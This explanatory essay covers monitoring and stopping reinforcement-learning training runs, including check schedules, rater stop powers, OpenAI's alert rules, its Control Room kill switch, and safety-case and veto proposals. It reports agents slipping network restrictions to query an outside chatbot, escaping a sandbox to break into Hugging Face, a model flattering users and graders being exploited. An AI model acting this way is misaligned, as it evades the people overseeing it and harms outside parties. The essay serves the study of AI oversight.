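The formula also assumes that $d$ stays constant, but a bug that earns higher reward usually spreads, so $d$ rises. Suppose daily checks have a 10 percent chance of catching a bug on the first day, 30 percent on the second and 90 percent from then on. The expected delay is about 50 hours, compared with 228 if the chance stayed at 10 percent.

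Restarting takes some additional compute because the team has to return to the last checkpoint saved before the bug began. If it saves a checkpoint every 12 hours, it has to repeat another six hours of training on average.

### A schedule for a long run

Different bugs become visible at different times, so a team needs several kinds of check.

| Check | When | Bugs it suits | Bugs it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
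| Short trial run | Before the long run | Reversed signs, broken graders, missing end markers | Bugs that appear only after long training |
| Dense reading | In the first steps and after every change of code, data or reward | Bugs that the change introduced | Slow drift |
| Automatic checks | At every checkpoint | Known faults, jumps in length or refusals, falling held-out accuracy | Faults that nobody measures |
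| Human reading | At fixed gates, such as 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the run | New habits and faults that spread late | Rare faults |

In the first steps, the model has barely changed, so its text shows little about the reward. The reader should mainly compare the outputs with their rewards and check the exact input to the grader. The same applies after a mid-run change. The GPT-2 sign error, for example, came from reorganizing code that had worked before.

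A trial run of a few hundred steps would have missed some of the bugs and bad goals that appeared late, such as the critique model that learned to repeat itself. A team can make the trial reveal more by weakening the KL penalty. In the formula for the best possible model, halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the effect of a half-point error from a factor of 148 to about 22,000. The weaker penalty may also produce strange text that the real run would not, so an odd result in the trial doesn't prove there is a bug.

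In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller training runs and evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI wanted to assess the model's behavior and test its safeguards, but smaller runs can also expose objective bugs.

Gates work only if they are close enough together. The forum post *openai preparedness framework* summarizes OpenAI's first framework for severe risks, which called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. This spacing makes sense for capabilities that grow with compute, but it is too wide for catching bugs, because if a run ends at a doubling, half its compute is used between the last two gates.

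After its GPT-2 experiments, OpenAI recommended collecting a large batch of ratings, training on it, and then collecting the next, instead of collecting ratings continuously during training. OpenAI wanted to make quality control and debugging easier, but the pauses between batches also give someone time to read the outputs before training continues.

### The Andon cord

In a Toyota factory, any assembly-line worker can pull an Andon cord to signal a problem and, if necessary, stop the line. In 2019 OpenAI suggested giving raters a similar power. With it, they could have stopped the faulty GPT-2 run while the researchers slept. Raters answered quickly enough that they could have raised the alarm early in the night.

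Raters who can stop a run would sometimes stop a sound one. Suppose 50 raters each make 400 comparisons a day, spread evenly around the clock, and raise a false alarm once in 10,000 comparisons. If one alarm were enough to stop the run, there would be two false stops a day. Requiring an alarm from a second rater within an hour would reduce that to about one every six days. An obvious fault like GPT-2's explicit text would still stop the run quickly, because nearly every rater would see it.

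Letting raters stop a run is less useful for faults they don't recognize or don't mind. For example, the raters who preferred copied summaries would have had no reason to stop the run in which the model learned to copy.

Pausing a run may also save less compute than it seems to. If the team has reserved the processors and has no other work for them, an idle hour wastes as much compute as an hour of bad training. The team saves compute by finding the bug sooner, so pulling the cord should wake an engineer as well as pause the run. If an alarm had only paused the GPT-2 run until morning, OpenAI would have avoided paying for further ratings but still lost a night of training.

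It can therefore be reasonable to let the run continue while someone investigates an ordinary objective bug. Pausing immediately makes more sense when other jobs can use the processors, nobody is available to investigate, or the model could do damage outside the run.

### How OpenAI monitors and stops runs

The most detailed public statements from 2026 come from OpenAI, and they mainly concern damage outside the run. Its monitors look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to bypass safeguards. A model that had learned to drop minus signs would not trigger them, but the rules for responding to an alarm would also help with objective bugs.

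In August, OpenAI described a system that examines a model's internal activity at every token and passes possible problems to automated investigators. Help Net Security reports that it adds about 20 percent to the cost of running the monitored models. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after a concern arises. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the responsible teams are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

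During a training run on September 20, an agent used a gap in its network restrictions to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went out about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The time before the alert was only about 7 percent of the total delay.

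OpenAI said the automatic stop's failure had caused "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Under the August rule, the team should apparently have paused the run after 30 minutes unless they had shown that the alert was false. Checking more often would have saved at most 12 minutes, while a clear decision could have saved about two hours.

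In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a research job's access to its model. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After an order to stop, the job loses access to the model within 35 seconds. Control Room is designed to block all requests if it fails. OpenAI says it has deployed the service across its research infrastructure.

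CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that both researchers and monitoring systems can order a stop. This is close to an Andon cord, but these accounts don't mention raters. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many stops were false alarms. Without those figures, outsiders can't judge whether staff would hesitate to order a stop.

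OpenAI tested whether its newer monitoring would have caught its agents' July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. When it replayed the recorded activity, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this was more than 30 hours before the break-in. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the expanded system after it knew about the incident. The September run is better evidence because the monitor raised that alarm during live training.

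### Proposed rules for continuing a run

On September 28, OpenAI published guidelines that go further than its August rules. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, they would write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework.

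Parts of the guidelines apply directly to objective bugs. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists manual and automated reviews of training datasets, changes to graders so they penalize attempts to exploit tests, and a rule against showing automated graders the model's reasoning. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则：高级管理人员应有否决权* also reports a proposal to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading outputs. Such a record would have made it easier to identify which later models had learned from rollouts containing goblins.

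The guidelines also call for an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This would protect a run whose developers are asleep, but it wouldn't have stopped the September run, because a staff member acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The August rule is stronger here because it requires a decision, not just an acknowledgment.

By November, OpenAI was reporting that it had put some of these proposals into practice, though these are its own accounts. Raj writes that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release.

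### Warnings that contradict good scores

The power to stop a run is of little use if the people who notice a problem can't persuade anyone to use it. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's testers felt vaguely uneasy about a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, but the company gave more weight to good test results and launched it.

Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy for severe risks, internal safety leaders make recommendations and the company's leadership decides. The September 2026 guidelines would give individual reviewers more power. As 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a team member would look for weaknesses in the safety case and write a dissent, which the training team would have to answer. The senior reviewers, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, could each veto the run, so someone with a vague concern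 would need to convince only one of them.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi would also like the board and technical staff to have vetoes, so that the power isn't concentrated at one level of management. More vetoes catch more faults but also stop more sound runs. Suppose each reviewer misses 40 percent of faulty runs and wrongly blocks 5 percent of sound ones. If their errors are independent, three reviewers with vetoes will miss about 6 percent of faulty runs and block 14 percent of sound ones, while five will miss 1 percent and block 23 percent. Reviewers who read the same safety case will often make the same mistakes, so adding more of them would probably change both rates by less than this.

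A less disruptive rule would let any experienced tester delay a launch by a day without naming the fault. During that day, other people would compare outputs from the new and old models without knowing which was which. The team would record whether each warning was right. If 5 of 20 warnings were right, the company would have delayed launches by an average of four days for each fault found, and would know how seriously to take the next warning. The reviewer should be someone who isn't responsible for the launch date.

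OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 shows that internal concerns can stop a launch. But the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, so the case doesn't show what OpenAI would do if testers were uneasy but the scores were good.

Pressure to launch can weaken any of these rules. *‘Time for trial and error is over’*, in The Business Times, reports that David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, resigned. He wrote that the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

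Outside experts may soon provide some independent evidence. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations to assess its models and safeguards. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will focus on monitoring and debugging training runs. He welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised.

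Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic has announced a pause between models, rather than during a run. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research to improve the capabilities of later models. The pause is meant to slow the process by which AI systems help build their successors. It could also give staff time to find an objective bug before it affects the next model, but two weeks would have been too short for the goblin habit, whose cause OpenAI took months to find.
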